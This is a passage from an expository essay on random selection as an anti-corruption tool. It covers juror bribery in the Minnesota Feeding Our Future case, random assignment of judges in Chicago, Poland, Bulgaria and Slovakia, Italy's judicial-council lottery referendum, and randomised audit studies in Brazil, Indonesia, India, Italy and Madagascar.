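The shortfall of 349 was therefore about 29 standard deviations, far more than chance could plausibly explain. The Court held that the county had to justify the gap and had failed to do so. The same comparison could have shown that the Medici had skewed the bags of names in Florence.

### How a federal court picks a jury today

An American federal court now draws names several times before a trial begins, and people make choices between the draws.

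| Step | What happens | Who can affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Source list | The court starts with lists of voters and may add others, such as licensed drivers | Officials who keep the lists, and people who never register |
| First draw | The court draws names at random and sends out questionnaires | People who have moved or don't reply |
| Second draw | The court removes people who don't qualify, such as non-citizens, and draws from the rest to issue summonses | Clerks and judges who apply the rules |
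| Excuses | The court lets some people off, for example for hardship | The person asking, and the court |
| Courtroom draw | A clerk calls names at random from those who turned up | Nobody, if the draw is honest |
| Questioning | The judge removes anyone who seems unable to be impartial | The judge, and lawyers who argue for a removal |
| Peremptory challenges | Each side removes a limited number of people without giving a reason | The lawyers on both sides |

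Excuses matter most in long trials, which many people can't afford to sit through. Federal courts paid jurors $50 a day in 2024, and Minnesota's state courts paid $20. Kevin Burke, a senior Minnesota judge, told The Minnesota Star Tribune that low pay was a bigger obstacle to finding jurors than fear of criminals (*Feeding Our Future attempted bribery case could affect other trials in Minnesota*, 2024).

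In most federal felony trials, the prosecution can make six peremptory challenges, which remove potential jurors without a stated reason, and the defence can make ten. The Supreme Court has banned challenges based on race since 1986, but a lawyer can usually offer another reason. Over six trials of Curtis Flowers, a Black defendant, Mississippi prosecutors removed 41 of the 42 Black potential jurors they could have challenged. The Court overturned his last conviction in 2019.

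Flowers's case was extreme. For *The Jury Sunshine Project* (2018), Ronald Wright, Kami Chavis and Gregory Parks gathered records from more than 1,300 felony trials in North Carolina. Prosecutors removed about 20 per cent of the Black people available and 10 per cent of the white people. Defence lawyers then removed about 10 per cent of the remaining Black people and 22 per cent of the remaining white people. Together, these rates imply that about 72 per cent of the Black people and 70 per cent of the white people remained after both sides' challenges. The two biases nearly cancelled out on average, but not necessarily in any particular trial.

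Peremptory challenges are a poor way to pack a jury, because they let a lawyer remove potential jurors without giving a reason but not add sympathetic ones. England abolished them for defendants in 1988. The questioning before the challenges creates a bigger risk of bribery, because it shows the defendants who the jurors are.

### A gift bag in Minnesota

In April 2024 seven people went on trial in Minneapolis, accused of stealing more than $40 million meant for feeding children during the pandemic, part of a larger fraud centred on a non-profit called Feeding Our Future. The court kept the jurors' names from the public, but the defendants and their lawyers briefly saw a list of them during jury selection. Several defendants allegedly copied the list, MPR News reported in *After juror bribe attempt, judge tightens security* (2025). FBI agents later found jurors' names on slips of paper inside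 a water bottle at the home of the lead defendant, Abdiaziz Farah.

According to *Five Indicted in Feeding Our Future Jury Bribery Scheme* (2024), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Minnesota, the plotters chose a 23-year-old woman known in court as Juror 52 because she was the youngest juror and, they believed, the only one who was not white. They looked her up online, watched her house and bought a GPS tracker for her car. They also wrote instructions telling her to vote not guilty on every count for every defendant and listing arguments to persuade the other jurors.

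Ladan Ali, whom the plotters recruited to deliver the money, told one of them that she had met the juror in a bar and that the juror wanted $500,000. The meeting never happened, according to MPR News' *Final defendant sentenced in Feeding Our Future jury bribery plot* (2026). The men raised $200,000, and Ali kept $80,000 of it. On the evening of 2 June she left the other $120,000 in a gift bag with the juror's father-in-law and promised more for an acquittal. Farah's youngest brother filmed the delivery from a car as proof for the others.

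Juror 52 came home, found out about the money and called the police. The next morning Judge Nancy Brasel replaced her with one of the alternates, spare jurors who had heard the whole trial. The judge questioned the other 17 jurors and alternates, detained the defendants and had an FBI agent take their phones. She also sequestered the jury, keeping its members in a hotel and away from outside contact. When one juror called home to explain this, a relative asked, "Is it because of the bribe?" The judge dismissed that juror too, according to Fortune's *Feds are seeking the person who left $120,000 in cash* (2024).

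The jury convicted five of the seven defendants of fraud and acquitted two, including Abdiaziz's brother Said. Another juror said in MPR News' *Feeding Our Future juror describes deliberations, bribery shock* (2026) that the evidence against Said was suspicious but did not prove every part of any charge. Said had helped to fund the bribe, but it played no part in his acquittal because the remaining jurors learned of it only after giving their verdict.

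All five people charged over the bribe pleaded guilty. Abdiaziz Farah received ten years, to be served after his 28-year sentence for fraud, and Said received six and a half. Abdimajid Nur received five years on top of ten for fraud. The brother who filmed the delivery received nearly five years. Ali, the last to be sentenced, received four years on 20 November 2026.

The lottery protected this jury at first, because nobody could have known before the trial that Juror 52 would be on it. But the defendants then had almost six weeks to find her, whereas an Athenian jury learned which case it would hear and decided it on the same day.

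### Hiding and isolating jurors

A court can keep jurors' names even from the lawyers. Burke objected that anonymous juries make trials less open and that lawyers may miss signs of a juror's bias. Anonymity also doesn't stop a juror from offering to sell a vote. The anonymous jury that acquitted the New York mob boss John Gotti at his 1987 racketeering trial included George Pape, who had a friend with links to Gotti's circle and sold his vote for $60,000.

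For the second Feeding Our Future trial, in 2025, Brasel chose a milder measure. The defendants could read the jurors' questionnaires and take notes but had to give the notes to their lawyers before leaving the courthouse. She also kept reporters and the public out of the courtroom during jury selection. They watched from another room on a video feed that did not show the jurors.

Sequestration blocks most outside contact, but it is expensive and hard on jurors. Brasel's jury spent four nights in a hotel. Sequestering it from the start, when the plotters were already choosing their target, would have meant about seven weeks there. Burke said a stay that long would get "pushback from jurors."

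### One vote or twelve

American juries must be unanimous to convict or acquit anyone of a serious crime. Suppose the evidence is strong enough that every honest juror will vote guilty. A defendant who wants to buy an acquittal then needs all twelve votes. At $120,000 each, they would cost $1.44 million, and any juror who refused could go to the police. Even if each juror had an 80 per cent chance of accepting, the chance that all twelve would accept is

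$$0.8^{12}\approx 0.07$$

One juror who refuses to convict is enough to deadlock the jury. Bribing one costs $120,000 and works 80 per cent of the time, provided the juror holds out against the other eleven. A deadlock is worth less to the defendant than an acquittal, because prosecutors can try the case again before a new jury. But it gives the defendant time, during which witnesses may die or change their minds and prosecutors may offer a better deal. The Minnesota plotters tried to bribe only one juror but hoped for all twelve votes, so they supplied Juror 52 with arguments to use on the others.

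In 1967 England made deadlocks harder to buy by allowing verdicts of ten to two, partly because of fears that criminals were bribing and threatening jurors. A defendant there needs three jurors to block a conviction. If each approach to a juror has the same 80 per cent chance of success, all three succeed about 51 per cent of the time. The rule also makes an acquittal slightly easier to buy, since it takes ten votes instead of twelve, and it lets a jury convict despite the honest doubts of two members. American courts can't copy it for serious crimes, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the Constitution requires unanimity.

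English courts can also try a case without a jury if there is a real danger of tampering and no reasonable protection would be enough. They first used this power for a £1.75 million robbery at Heathrow airport, after an earlier trial had collapsed over suspected jury tampering. A judge sitting alone convicted four men in 2010. The verdict depended on one official whose identity the defendants knew, instead of twelve ordinary people.

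### How often do people bribe jurors?

Nobody knows how common jury bribery is, because both parties to a successful bribe want to keep it secret. The Minnesota plot came to light because the juror reported it. If she had taken the money and held out, the result might have looked like an honest disagreement, so the number of deadlocked juries doesn't show how common bribery is either.

Lawyers in Minnesota thought attempts to bribe jurors were very rare, though they could count only the attempts that somebody had exposed. The chief federal defender, Katherian Roe, said in 2024 that it had happened once in the district's history. The Minnesota Star Tribune traced the state's last known case to 1961, when a court convicted the Minneapolis gangster Kid Cann of trying to bribe a juror.

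The effect of the draw would be hard to isolate even with better figures. England introduced the box in 1730 along with new limits on repeat service and property rules for jurors, and nobody had counted bribes beforehand. The American reform of 1968 changed who got onto the jury lists, but many courts were already drawing trial juries from those lists at random. Modern courts combine the lottery with unanimous verdicts, alternate jurors and long prison sentences for bribery, so a low rate of bribery could be due as much to those measures as to the draw.

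## Judges: assigning cases and council seats by lot

A judge who sits without a jury decides the case alone, so anyone who can choose the judge needs only one who takes bribes or already agrees with them. Many courts prevent people from choosing their judge by assigning cases at random. In Chicago, a supervising judge assigned cases himself and made money from it.

### Operation Greylord

Operation Greylord was an FBI undercover investigation into the courts of Cook County, which includes Chicago. In *U.S. v. Murphy*, the appeals judge Easterbrook (1985) described how bribery worked in the county's traffic court. The court's supervising judge, Richard LeFevour, decided which judges heard major cases, such as drunk driving, and which heard minor ones. From 1975 a lawyer regularly gave a list of his day's cases to LeFevour's cousin, a police officer. LeFevour assigned some of these cases to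 Judge John Murphy, who acquitted the defendants or gave them lenient sentences. Later that day the lawyer paid LeFevour through the cousin.

Murphy got none of that money, but LeFevour's assignments let him collect his own. LeFevour regularly gave major cases only to judges who would deal with his cousin. Lawyers known as "miracle workers" then paid Murphy $100 a case. Prosecutors testified that they won as many as 90 per cent of their major cases against public defenders, but almost none against miracle workers.

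In 1981 LeFevour took charge of a larger group of courts. One of its judges, Thaddeus Kowalski, had driven out the "hustlers", lawyers who solicited clients outside the courtroom and took their bail refunds as fees. He did this by refusing to let them collect the refunds. Kowalski explained this to LeFevour, who praised him but promptly transferred him and gave his courtroom to Murphy. The hustlers came back and paid LeFevour and his cousin $2,500 a month.

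The scheme came to light because an outsider, Brocton Lockwood, saw it and told the Justice Department. Lockwood was a judge from southern Illinois who was filling in at traffic court. According to *The legacy of Greylord*, he then taped bribe offers with a recorder hidden in his cowboy boot. Agents posed as corrupt lawyers and put fake cases through the courts. Burleigh reported in *Greylord* that prosecutors had charged 93 people, including 15 judges, by August 1989. Thirteen of the judges had pleaded guilty or been convicted at trial.

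Cook County had more than 300 judges. If it had drawn the judge for each case from all of them, a briber would have got one of those thirteen about 4 per cent of the time, though other corrupt judges may have escaped detection. A draw among only the judges who heard major traffic cases would have achieved much less, because LeFevour had picked them for their willingness to deal with his cousin. After the scandal, the county's chief judge began rotating judges and staff between courtrooms to keep them from becoming entrenched.

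### How random assignment works

A clerk registers a new case and records its type. Software then draws a judge at random from those who hear such cases, leaving out any with a conflict of interest. It may give busier judges a lower chance of being drawn. Officials can reassign the case if the judge falls ill or withdraws.

Once the court announces which judge was drawn, a briber may have months to approach that judge, but he didn't choose the judge, who may report him.

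### A pool of one judge

American federal courts have officially favoured random assignment since 1995, according to U.S. Courts. But many of the 94 district courts are split into divisions, and some assign a case only among the judges of the division where the plaintiff files it. Some rural divisions have just one judge. The law professors Anderson and Gugliuzza (2024) point out in *The Judicial Conference and Its Random Assignment "Policy"* that in many federal courts all or nearly all cases go to a single judge. Plaintiffs who file there know in advance which judge they will get, even though nobody can rig the draw.

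In 2022 opponents of abortion sued to overturn the government's approval of the drug mifepristone. Senate Democrats complained in their *Letter to Judicial Conference on Judge Shopping* that the plaintiffs could have sued anywhere in the country but chose Amarillo, Texas, because they knew they had an ally in its judge, Matthew Kacsmaryk. He suspended the approval in 2023, and the Supreme Court rejected the case a year later because the plaintiffs lacked standing. The plaintiffs chose Kacsmaryk for his views, and nobody suggested that he was bribed.

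Anyone could detect judge shopping by counting where plaintiffs filed. By 2021 one judge in Waco, Texas, had nearly a quarter of the country's patent cases. Chief Justice John Roberts raised concerns about such filings that year, according to Sterne Kessler's *Judge Shopping Policy Revisal May Make Issue Worse*. In July 2022 the district's chief judge ordered officials to spread Waco's new patent cases at random among twelve judges.

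In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, which sets policy for the federal courts, went further and called for a draw among all the judges in a district whenever a civil case seeks to block or compel a state or federal policy. The policy leaves out criminal and bankruptcy cases, according to ABA Journal's *U.S. courts clarify policy limiting 'judge shopping'*. The Judicial Conference's *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in District Courts* also suggests that a lone judge could share cases with judges in other divisions. But the guidance was not binding, and within weeks the district that includes Amarillo decided not to make any changes.

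### Poland's secret software

Poland has used software called SLPS to assign cases since 2018. The Ministry of Justice developed it under Zbigniew Ziobro, who was also chief prosecutor and so had an interest in who heard criminal cases. The draw itself was the weak point, because nobody outside the ministry could check it.

Campaigners went to court to find out how the algorithm for assigning judges worked. Sieć Obywatelska's *Mysterious random judge allocation algorithm* reports that one court refused on the grounds that outsiders might use the information to interfere with the draw. The Supreme Administrative Court later held that the algorithm could count as public information, according to DELab UW's *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as Public Information*, and the ministry published a 46-page description. Jan Żankowski, an engineer at the foundation Moje Państwo, replied that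 people could fully trust the system only if the ministry also published the system's inputs, such as the list of judges and their workload settings, and its source of randomness. Without those, nobody can rerun a draw to check whether the description matches what happened.

The lower court's worry applies to a badly designed system. Athenians could see how their allotment machine worked, but they couldn't predict the dice. If a program's random numbers are unpredictable, publishing its rules does not help anyone cheat.

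The dispute has since reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, in a Polish case about whether a judge assigned by SLPS satisfies the right to an independent tribunal established by law. EU Law Radar notes that neither the parties nor the judge can verify how the program works, and that Polish law gives the judge no remedy against an assignment.

In October 2025 Waldemar Żurek, a later justice minister, said that judges called the system the "ziobrolotek", a pun on Ziobro's name and the national lottery. He cited computer specialists who said one person in the ministry could decide who got which case (300polityka, *Żurek*, 2025). Żurek is an opponent of Ziobro, and the secrecy behind the accusation also makes it hard to test. He announced that on panels of three, the software would draw only the rapporteur, the judge who leads the case. The head of the court department would choose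 the other two under a set procedure. If that procedure leaves the head much freedom, one official will in effect choose two of the three judges.

### Tampering in Bulgaria and Slovakia

In November 2014 Bulgaria's Supreme Judicial Council investigated how the Sofia City Court had picked a judge for a large bank's insolvency case. The court had not sent the council the record of the first selection and blamed its internet connection. The council found no evidence for this excuse, according to BTA's *Check Finds Failure in Court Case Random Distribution System*. A missing record matters because an official who can discard a draw can repeat it until he gets the judge he wants, without tampering with the software.

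Bulgaria's judges' association demanded new software, but the replacement was vulnerable too. The Sofia City Prosecutor's Office (2020) opened an investigation after an audit found that a user with access to one court could assign cases in another. The logs also showed suspicious activity from several internet addresses.

Under a 2004 law, Slovak courts must assign cases electronically at random. Before that, a judge had been able to assign a case to himself, which the European Court of Human Rights later ruled unfair in *DMD Group, a.s. v. Slovakia* (Council of Europe, 2010). The businessman Marian Kočner and a Bratislava judge, Vladimír Sklenka, discussed getting round the new system by infecting it with malware, manipulating the business register, or having Sklenka select the judges. The Slovak Spectator (2019) and other newspapers revealed these plans when they reported on Kočner's phone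 messages.

Kočner also influenced judges without controlling the draw. According to OCCRP's *Slovak Businessman Accused of Masterminding Jan Kuciak's Murder*, one judge pressured a subordinate to rule in Kočner's favour, and Kočner paid another judge at least €170,000 to issue favourable rulings or pressure colleagues. Random assignment gives little protection if a judge's superiors are corrupt.

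### Testing whether assignments are random

An outsider can look for rigging without seeing the software, as long as the court publishes who heard each case. Suppose a court has ten judges with equal workloads, and a law firm has filed 40 cases there. A fair draw would give each judge about four. If Judge A got eleven, the binomial formula gives the chance of a result at least that high:

$$P(X\ge 11)=\sum_{k=11}^{40}\binom{40}{k}(0.1)^k(0.9)^{40-k}\approx 0.0015$$

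This is about one in 680, which looks like strong evidence if the observer already suspected Judge A. But if he looked through all ten judges for the highest number, the chance that at least one had eleven or more cases is nearly ten times as high, about one in 70. If he also checked 50 such firms, he would have made 500 comparisons and could expect about 0.7 results this extreme even in an honest court. He should therefore treat the first result as a lead and test Judge A again on the firm's next 40 cases.

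A general test for unevenness can miss this kind of rigging. The usual one, the chi-squared test, compares the observed number of cases $O$ with the expected number $E$ for every judge and adds up the differences:

$$\chi^2=\sum\frac{(O-E)^2}{E}$$

If seven of the other judges got three of the firm's cases each and two got four, the total is 14. A fair draw among ten judges would produce a total at least that high about 12 per cent of the time, so the test would not flag the result as suspicious. The court's overall caseload might look even less suspicious, because Judge A could have exactly a tenth of all cases and still have far too many of this firm's.

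An outsider checking the draw also has to work out correctly how many cases a judge should expect. If Judge A carried twice the normal workload, a fair draw would send him about seven of the firm's cases, and he would get eleven or more about one time in ten. The outsider therefore needs the list of eligible judges and their workloads, which are among the inputs Żankowski wanted the Polish ministry to publish.

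Bulgarian criminal courts seat lay jurors alongside professional judges. The investigative site Bivol found that one juror had sat in 24 of 27 cases heard by a deputy head of the Sofia City Court, and put the odds of this happening by chance at one in a number with more than forty digits. Even if the court had drawn two jurors for each case from a pool of only ten people, the odds would have been about one in 39 trillion. An inquiry by the Supreme Judicial Council confirmed that the allocation had not been random.

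### Italy's proposal to draw its judicial council

Whoever controls judges' careers can influence them even if cases are assigned fairly. In Italy, the Superior Council of the Judiciary (CSM) appoints, promotes and transfers judges and prosecutors, who together are called magistrates. Magistrates elect two thirds of its ordinary members and Parliament elects the rest. Organised factions, the *correnti*, dominate the magistrates' vote.

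In 2019 investigators used spyware on the phone of Luca Palamara, a prosecutor and former council member. They recorded him talking with serving members and two politicians about who should become Rome's chief prosecutor. Rome's prosecutors were trying to put one of those politicians on trial. Several council members resigned.

Giorgia Meloni's government responded with a constitutional reform that would have split the council in two, one for judges and one for prosecutors. *The Lot against the Government?*, by Malfertheiner and Romero Caro, describes how the lot would have worked. Two thirds of each council's drawn members would have come from among all judges or all prosecutors, depending on the council. Parliament would have compiled a list of law professors and lawyers with at least fifteen years' experience, and the remaining third would have been drawn from it. Members would have served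 for four years and could not have entered the next draw.

Supporters said the reform would make the judiciary more independent after the scandals over factions, according to Verfassungsblog (2026). Under a draw, a faction with 30 per cent of the judges would still have received about 30 per cent of the judges' seats on the council on average, but its leaders could no longer have decided which members got them. A draw would also not have prevented meetings like Palamara's, because everyone would have known the council members' names for four years.

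The "no" campaign, led by the magistrates' association, argued that a lottery would end council members' accountability to the colleagues who elect them, as I-CONnect's *Democratic Triumph or Missed Opportunity* reports. That loss is a drawback, but the same accountability lets a faction punish a member who votes against its wishes. Opponents also feared that splitting the council would be a first step towards putting prosecutors under the justice minister.

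Parliament's list was a weaker part of the design. De Carlo, in *Il sorteggio dei componenti laici del CSM e dell'Alta Corte*, treats the use of an election to compile it as an unresolved problem. The reform did not say how long the list had to be. If a governing majority filled it with allies, the draw would only decide which allies served, much as in Medici Florence. Lay members would hold a third of a council's seats, not counting ex officio members, so if they voted together they would need the votes of just over a quarter of the drawn magistrates to control it.

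Voters rejected the reform on 22 and 23 March 2026, by 53.24 to 46.76 per cent, on a turnout of 55.69 per cent. Some reports give higher figures for turnout and the "no" vote, apparently because they leave out Italians abroad, who favoured the reform. The result is weak evidence of what Italians think of lotteries, because they had to accept or reject the whole package. Malfertheiner and Romero Caro also argue that during the campaign the referendum became a vote on the government more than on the reform.

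The justice minister's chief of staff and a deputy justice minister resigned afterwards. In July the left-wing faction Magistratura democratica conceded in *Verso un nuovo Consiglio Superiore della Magistratura* (2026) that defending judicial independence could not mean simply keeping everything the same. But the old electoral system remained. On 25 and 26 October more than 9,000 magistrates were eligible to vote for 20 council members, who will serve from 2027 to 2031, according to Sky TG24's *Elezioni Csm, al via le votazioni per rinnovo membri* (2026).

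Three factions won 15 of the 20 seats. Area took seven, and Magistratura democratica and Unità per la Costituzione took four each. *Il nuovo Csm* (2026), an article in the right-wing newspaper Secolo d'Italia, which had backed the reform, called this proof that the "no" vote had preserved the status quo.

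## Random audits and randomly assigned inspectors

Courts use random assignment to stop people from choosing their judge. Governments also use lotteries to decide which officials and firms to audit, or who audits them. The evidence here is stronger than for Athens or Basel, because researchers could compare towns, villages and factories that had been assigned different audit arrangements by lottery.

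Studies of audits often mix three changes. Choosing whom to audit by lot prevents officials from knowing whether auditors will come, and prevents a government from sending auditors only to its opponents. Raising the chance of an audit makes corruption riskier, whether or not the choice is made by lot. Choosing the auditors by lot prevents the people being audited from picking a friendly one. Researchers may also use a lottery just to divide their subjects into groups. If the officials in one group of villages know for certain that auditors are coming, they face no lottery.

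### When the threat of an audit is enough

Economists usually treat deterrence as a gamble, following Gary Becker's 1968 account of crime. An official who cares only about money will stay honest if

$$G < p\times d\times F$$

Here $G$ is the gain from corruption, $p$ is the chance of an audit, $d$ is the chance that an audit of a corrupt official leads to punishment, and $F$ is how much he would lose if punished.

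Suppose a mayor can steal 10,000 pounds from a contract, punishment would cost him 100,000 pounds, and half of all audits of corrupt mayors end in punishment. If he has a 5 per cent chance of being audited, his expected punishment is 2,500 pounds, so he takes the money. If the chance is 25 per cent, his expected punishment is 12,500 pounds, so he stays honest. The chance of an audit has to exceed 20 per cent to deter him.

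A lottery can spread a few audits too thinly. Suppose there are 100 such mayors and the auditors can visit five towns a year. A draw among all 100 gives each mayor a 5 per cent risk and deters nobody. If the auditors announce the five towns in advance, they deter those five mayors, but the other 95 know they are safe. Suppose instead that the auditors draw a shortlist of 20 towns, publish it, and later draw five from it to audit. Every mayor on the list then faces a 25 per cent risk, so the same five audits deter 20 mayors. If punishment cost 500,000 pounds, a draw among all 100 towns would deter every mayor.

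### Brazil's lottery of municipalities

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began auditing municipalities chosen by public lottery. It used the same machinery as a popular national lottery and broadcast the results on television. In most rounds it drew 60 municipalities, with a separate draw in each state. The comptroller-general's office (CGU) then randomly chose which federally funded projects to inspect and sent 10 to 15 auditors for a week or two. The auditors could not inspect other projects without permission from headquarters. The CGU published their reports online and sent them to prosecutors, the federal police and the local legislature.

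A municipality's chance of being drawn averaged only 1.3 per cent per lottery. With four lotteries in a year, its annual risk was

$$1-(1-0.013)^4\approx 5.1\%$$

The CGU held between one and seven lotteries a year, depending on the federal budget, so mayors could not work out their risk of being audited over a whole term. But after an audit, a municipality was exempt from the next three to twelve lotteries, depending on the rule at the time, so its mayor knew it would not be drawn again for a while.

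*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compares municipalities audited for the first time with municipalities that had been audited before. Auditors found about 8 per cent less corruption in the second group, but no such reduction in mismanagement, such as badly completed paperwork.

The result is surprising, because an earlier audit did not make a later one more likely. Avis and colleagues suggest that mayors were unsure of the risk and took it more seriously after an audit. News of audits elsewhere seems to have had a similar effect. In municipalities with local media, each additional neighbouring municipality audited reduced corruption by 7.5 per cent. An audit also raised the chance of later legal action against corruption by 20 per cent, and in the researchers' model, mayors' fear of legal consequences accounts for 72 per cent of the fall in corruption.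 Voters also gave mayors a reason to avoid corruption. Ferraz and Finan had found in 2008 that when an audit came before an election, voters rewarded honest mayors and punished corrupt ones.

The 8 per cent figure measures the effect of having been audited, not the effect of the lottery. Every municipality in the comparison was already in the lottery, so those never audited may also have behaved better for fear of being drawn, and the figure would miss that benefit. On the other hand, an audit that officials ordered because of a complaint might have frightened a mayor just as much.

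### A shortlist with higher odds

In May 2009 the CGU tried something close to the shortlist described above. It drew 120 municipalities by lot and told their mayors that it would audit 30 of the 120 a year later. This raised their annual audit risk from about 5 to 25 per cent. Zamboni and Litschig (2018), in *Audit risk and rent extraction*, found that the share of audited money involved in corrupt purchasing fell by about 10 percentage points, and the share of purchases with evidence of corruption fell by about 15.

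Most of the improvement came from purchases where officials could restrict who bid. The higher risk of an audit made no difference to open auctions, which were less corrupt to begin with, and had no measurable effect on health care or on cash payments to poor families. Zamboni and Litschig attribute these differences to how easily people can see wrongdoing without an audit, what an audit can prove, and how severe the penalties are.

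| Activity | Can others see wrongdoing without an audit? | What an audit can prove | Possible penalties | Effect of higher audit risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | Rarely | A lot, because officials must document each step | Prison, fines, loss of job | Less corruption |
| Health care | Not easily | Little, because staff can dispute patients' complaints | Loss of job | None found |
| Cash payments | Often, because neighbours can see a family's income and children | Little that is new | Loss of benefit | None found, but most families already followed the rules |

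The comparison is small, with 30 municipalities from the shortlist and at most 90 others. It shows the effect of a higher audit risk, and the lottery put 120 mayors under that risk with only 30 audits. The experiment had no group of mayors who knew they would be audited, so it can't show whether a certain audit of 30 towns would have prevented more corruption than a possible audit of 120.

Officials may also have shifted their corruption to other funds or delayed it. The CGU checked only certain federal funds, so a mayor could have stolen local tax revenue instead. A mayor could also have waited until the risk of an audit fell back to 5 per cent in May 2010.

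Officials can wait out audits more easily when the audits are predictable. Zamboni and Litschig cite a study of Puerto Rico, where mayors could foresee when auditors would come. Audits just before an election reduced corruption by about 67 per cent in the short run, but by later rounds those municipalities were as corrupt as the ones audited after the election. The contrast with Brazil suggests that the effect lasts longer when audits are a surprise, although the two places differ in many other ways.

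### Certain audits in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken describes an experiment he ran in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government grants. Normally each project had about a 4 per cent chance of an audit. In a randomly chosen group of villages, officials learned before construction began that government auditors would definitely come and read out their findings at a public meeting.

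After the villages finished the roads, engineers dug holes in them to measure how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. Surveyors checked local prices and wages. Olken used this information to estimate what each road had cost, then compared the estimate with what the village said it had spent. He also built four short test roads to find out how much material is lost in honest construction.

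In villages with the usual audit risk, about 28 per cent of the reported spending on the main road items was missing, compared with about 19 per cent where an audit was certain. Olken puts the reduction at about eight percentage points across his estimates, though the one for the roads alone was only 4.8 points and could have been due to chance.

Officials knew the auditors were coming, so none of this reduction came from uncertainty about whether they would be audited. Villages that auditors visited both during and after construction showed no greater reduction than villages they visited only afterwards, so the threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than any corrections the auditors ordered.

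Even when an audit was guaranteed, almost a fifth of the money was unaccounted for. Auditors found problems in 90 per cent of the villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as missing receipts, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. In the earlier example, if only one audit in twenty led to the 100,000-pound punishment, a mayor who was certain to be audited would face an expected penalty of just 5,000 pounds, half of what the mayor could steal. The threat of losing an election seems to have helped in Indonesia. Where the village head faced re-election within two years, Olken estimated that only about 6 per cent of spending was missing when an audit was guaranteed.

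Some officials may have switched to favours that the auditors didn't check. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road than in other villages. People with many other social ties did not gain in the same way, which makes it less likely that relatives were hired because they were reliable workers. Olken regards this as suggestive evidence of nepotism.

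### Auditors paid by the factories they audit

Audits don't deter anyone if the auditor lies. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that might pollute heavily had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. The regulator could strike off auditors for inaccurate reports, and no audit firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. This rotation gave little protection because the factory also chose the next auditor.

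Factories that reported paying for an audit said they paid about 24,000 rupees ($510) on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors probably skipped at least some of the measurements.

In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a reform on 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent experts repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' visits, usually within days. In the second year, the researchers also paid more to auditors whose figures were accurate.

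Under the old system, auditors reported 73 per cent of smoke particle readings as just below the legal limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it, while independent checks found only 19 per cent in that range. Under the reform, auditors reported 39 per cent in that range and the checks found 14 per cent, so the gap fell from 54 percentage points to 25. About six months after the last audits, factories in the reformed system also had lower pollutant concentrations than the others.

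Nobody can say how much of this improvement came from the random assignment. Auditors had less reason to lie because they no longer depended on the factory for their next job, but they were also paid enough to do the work properly and knew that an expert might repeat it. If the regulator had chosen the auditors itself and kept the other changes, the results might have been just as good, provided nobody bribed the regulator.

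In another part of the experiment, Duflo and colleagues had government inspectors visit some factories about four times a year instead of two. The regulator cited these factories for more violations, but in a preliminary analysis their pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers think this was because several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty. More frequent visits raised $p$ in the deterrence condition but did little to raise $d$.

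### Italian mayors lose their choice of auditor

An Italian reform comes closer to isolating the effect of assigning auditors at random. Until 2011, mayors could choose the auditors who checked their municipality's accounts. The government then switched to random assignment as part of a larger austerity package. Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement* explains that the package's other measures took effect immediately, but each municipality switched only when its current auditor's term ended. Researchers could therefore compare municipalities that had already switched with those still waiting.

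Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that the reform broke the connections between mayors and auditors. Municipalities made lasting improvements in their budget surpluses and debt repayments, mainly by getting better at raising tax revenue. The gains were largest where the auditor had been most at risk of capture. They were also larger when auditors had more expertise, so a lottery that ignores skill could lose some of the benefit.

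These results concern budgets, and a town can improve its budget without becoming less corrupt. They also don't separate the effect of the lottery from the effect of mayors no longer choosing their auditors. A central office that assigned auditors by merit might have achieved the same results, but mayors could have lobbied it.

### Cheating on the draw in Madagascar

Customs software around the world assigns inspectors to imports at random so that importers can't choose a friendly one. Madagascar's main port, Toamasina, had such a system and about 16 inspectors. Importers there use customs brokers to file the declarations on which inspectors assess tax. A typical broker filed 173 declarations in six months, so if inspectors were equally busy, each should have handled about eleven of them.

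In *Corruption in Customs*, Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2023) looked for brokers and inspectors at one port who met much more often than random assignment would produce. About 10 per cent of declarations went to an inspector in breach of the random assignment rules. These declarations had more signs of tax evasion than others, yet the inspectors cleared them faster and were less likely to report fraud. The researchers estimate that honest treatment would have raised the tax on these declarations by 26 per cent, and the port's total tax revenue by 3 per cent. They observed no bribes, but they think brokers paid the customs computer staff or the port manager to get the inspectors they wanted.

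Two inspectors accounted for 55 per cent of the losses in any half-year. The most corrupt inspectors still collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues, because the rigging brought them the most valuable cargo. A manager who judged inspectors by revenue would therefore have rewarded the most corrupt ones.

Customs then had an outside organisation run the draw on its own software. The suspicious pairings almost disappeared, direct evidence that an honest draw can break up such arrangements. But after a few months the customs computer staff found a way round it. They seem to have switched off, for short periods, the trigger that sent declarations to the outside organisation. They withheld 7.2 per cent of all declarations from the draw this way and often gave them to the same inspectors as before.

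Chalendard and colleagues found the problem by comparing the declarations that brokers had filed with those that entered the draw. The outside organisation could not have found it by checking its own draws, because the draws were fair.

Insiders also undermined a scheme in India, described by Zamboni and Litschig, in which a non-profit organisation recorded whether nurses came to work. Absences fell at first, but eighteen months after the scheme began, it no longer had any effect because the programme's administrators had undercut it.

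### Bribing a stranger

A briber needs to trust the official to return the favour. In *Staff Rotation* (1999), the economist Klaus Abbink tested in the laboratory whether random assignment weakens this trust. Half the students played as firms and half as officials for 30 rounds, and the instructions never mentioned bribery.

In each round, a firm could offer an official up to nine tokens, which tripled in value if the official accepted. The official then chose between a fair decision and one that favoured the firm but cost each of the 16 other players three tokens. Accepting a bribe carried a 0.3 per cent risk that both players would lose all their earnings.

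If the firm pays six tokens and the official returns the favour, both end the round with 48. If the official keeps the bribe but decides fairly, the official gets 54 and the firm 28. An official who will never knowingly meet the firm again therefore has a reason to betray it, while one with a fixed partner could lose bribes in later rounds by doing so.

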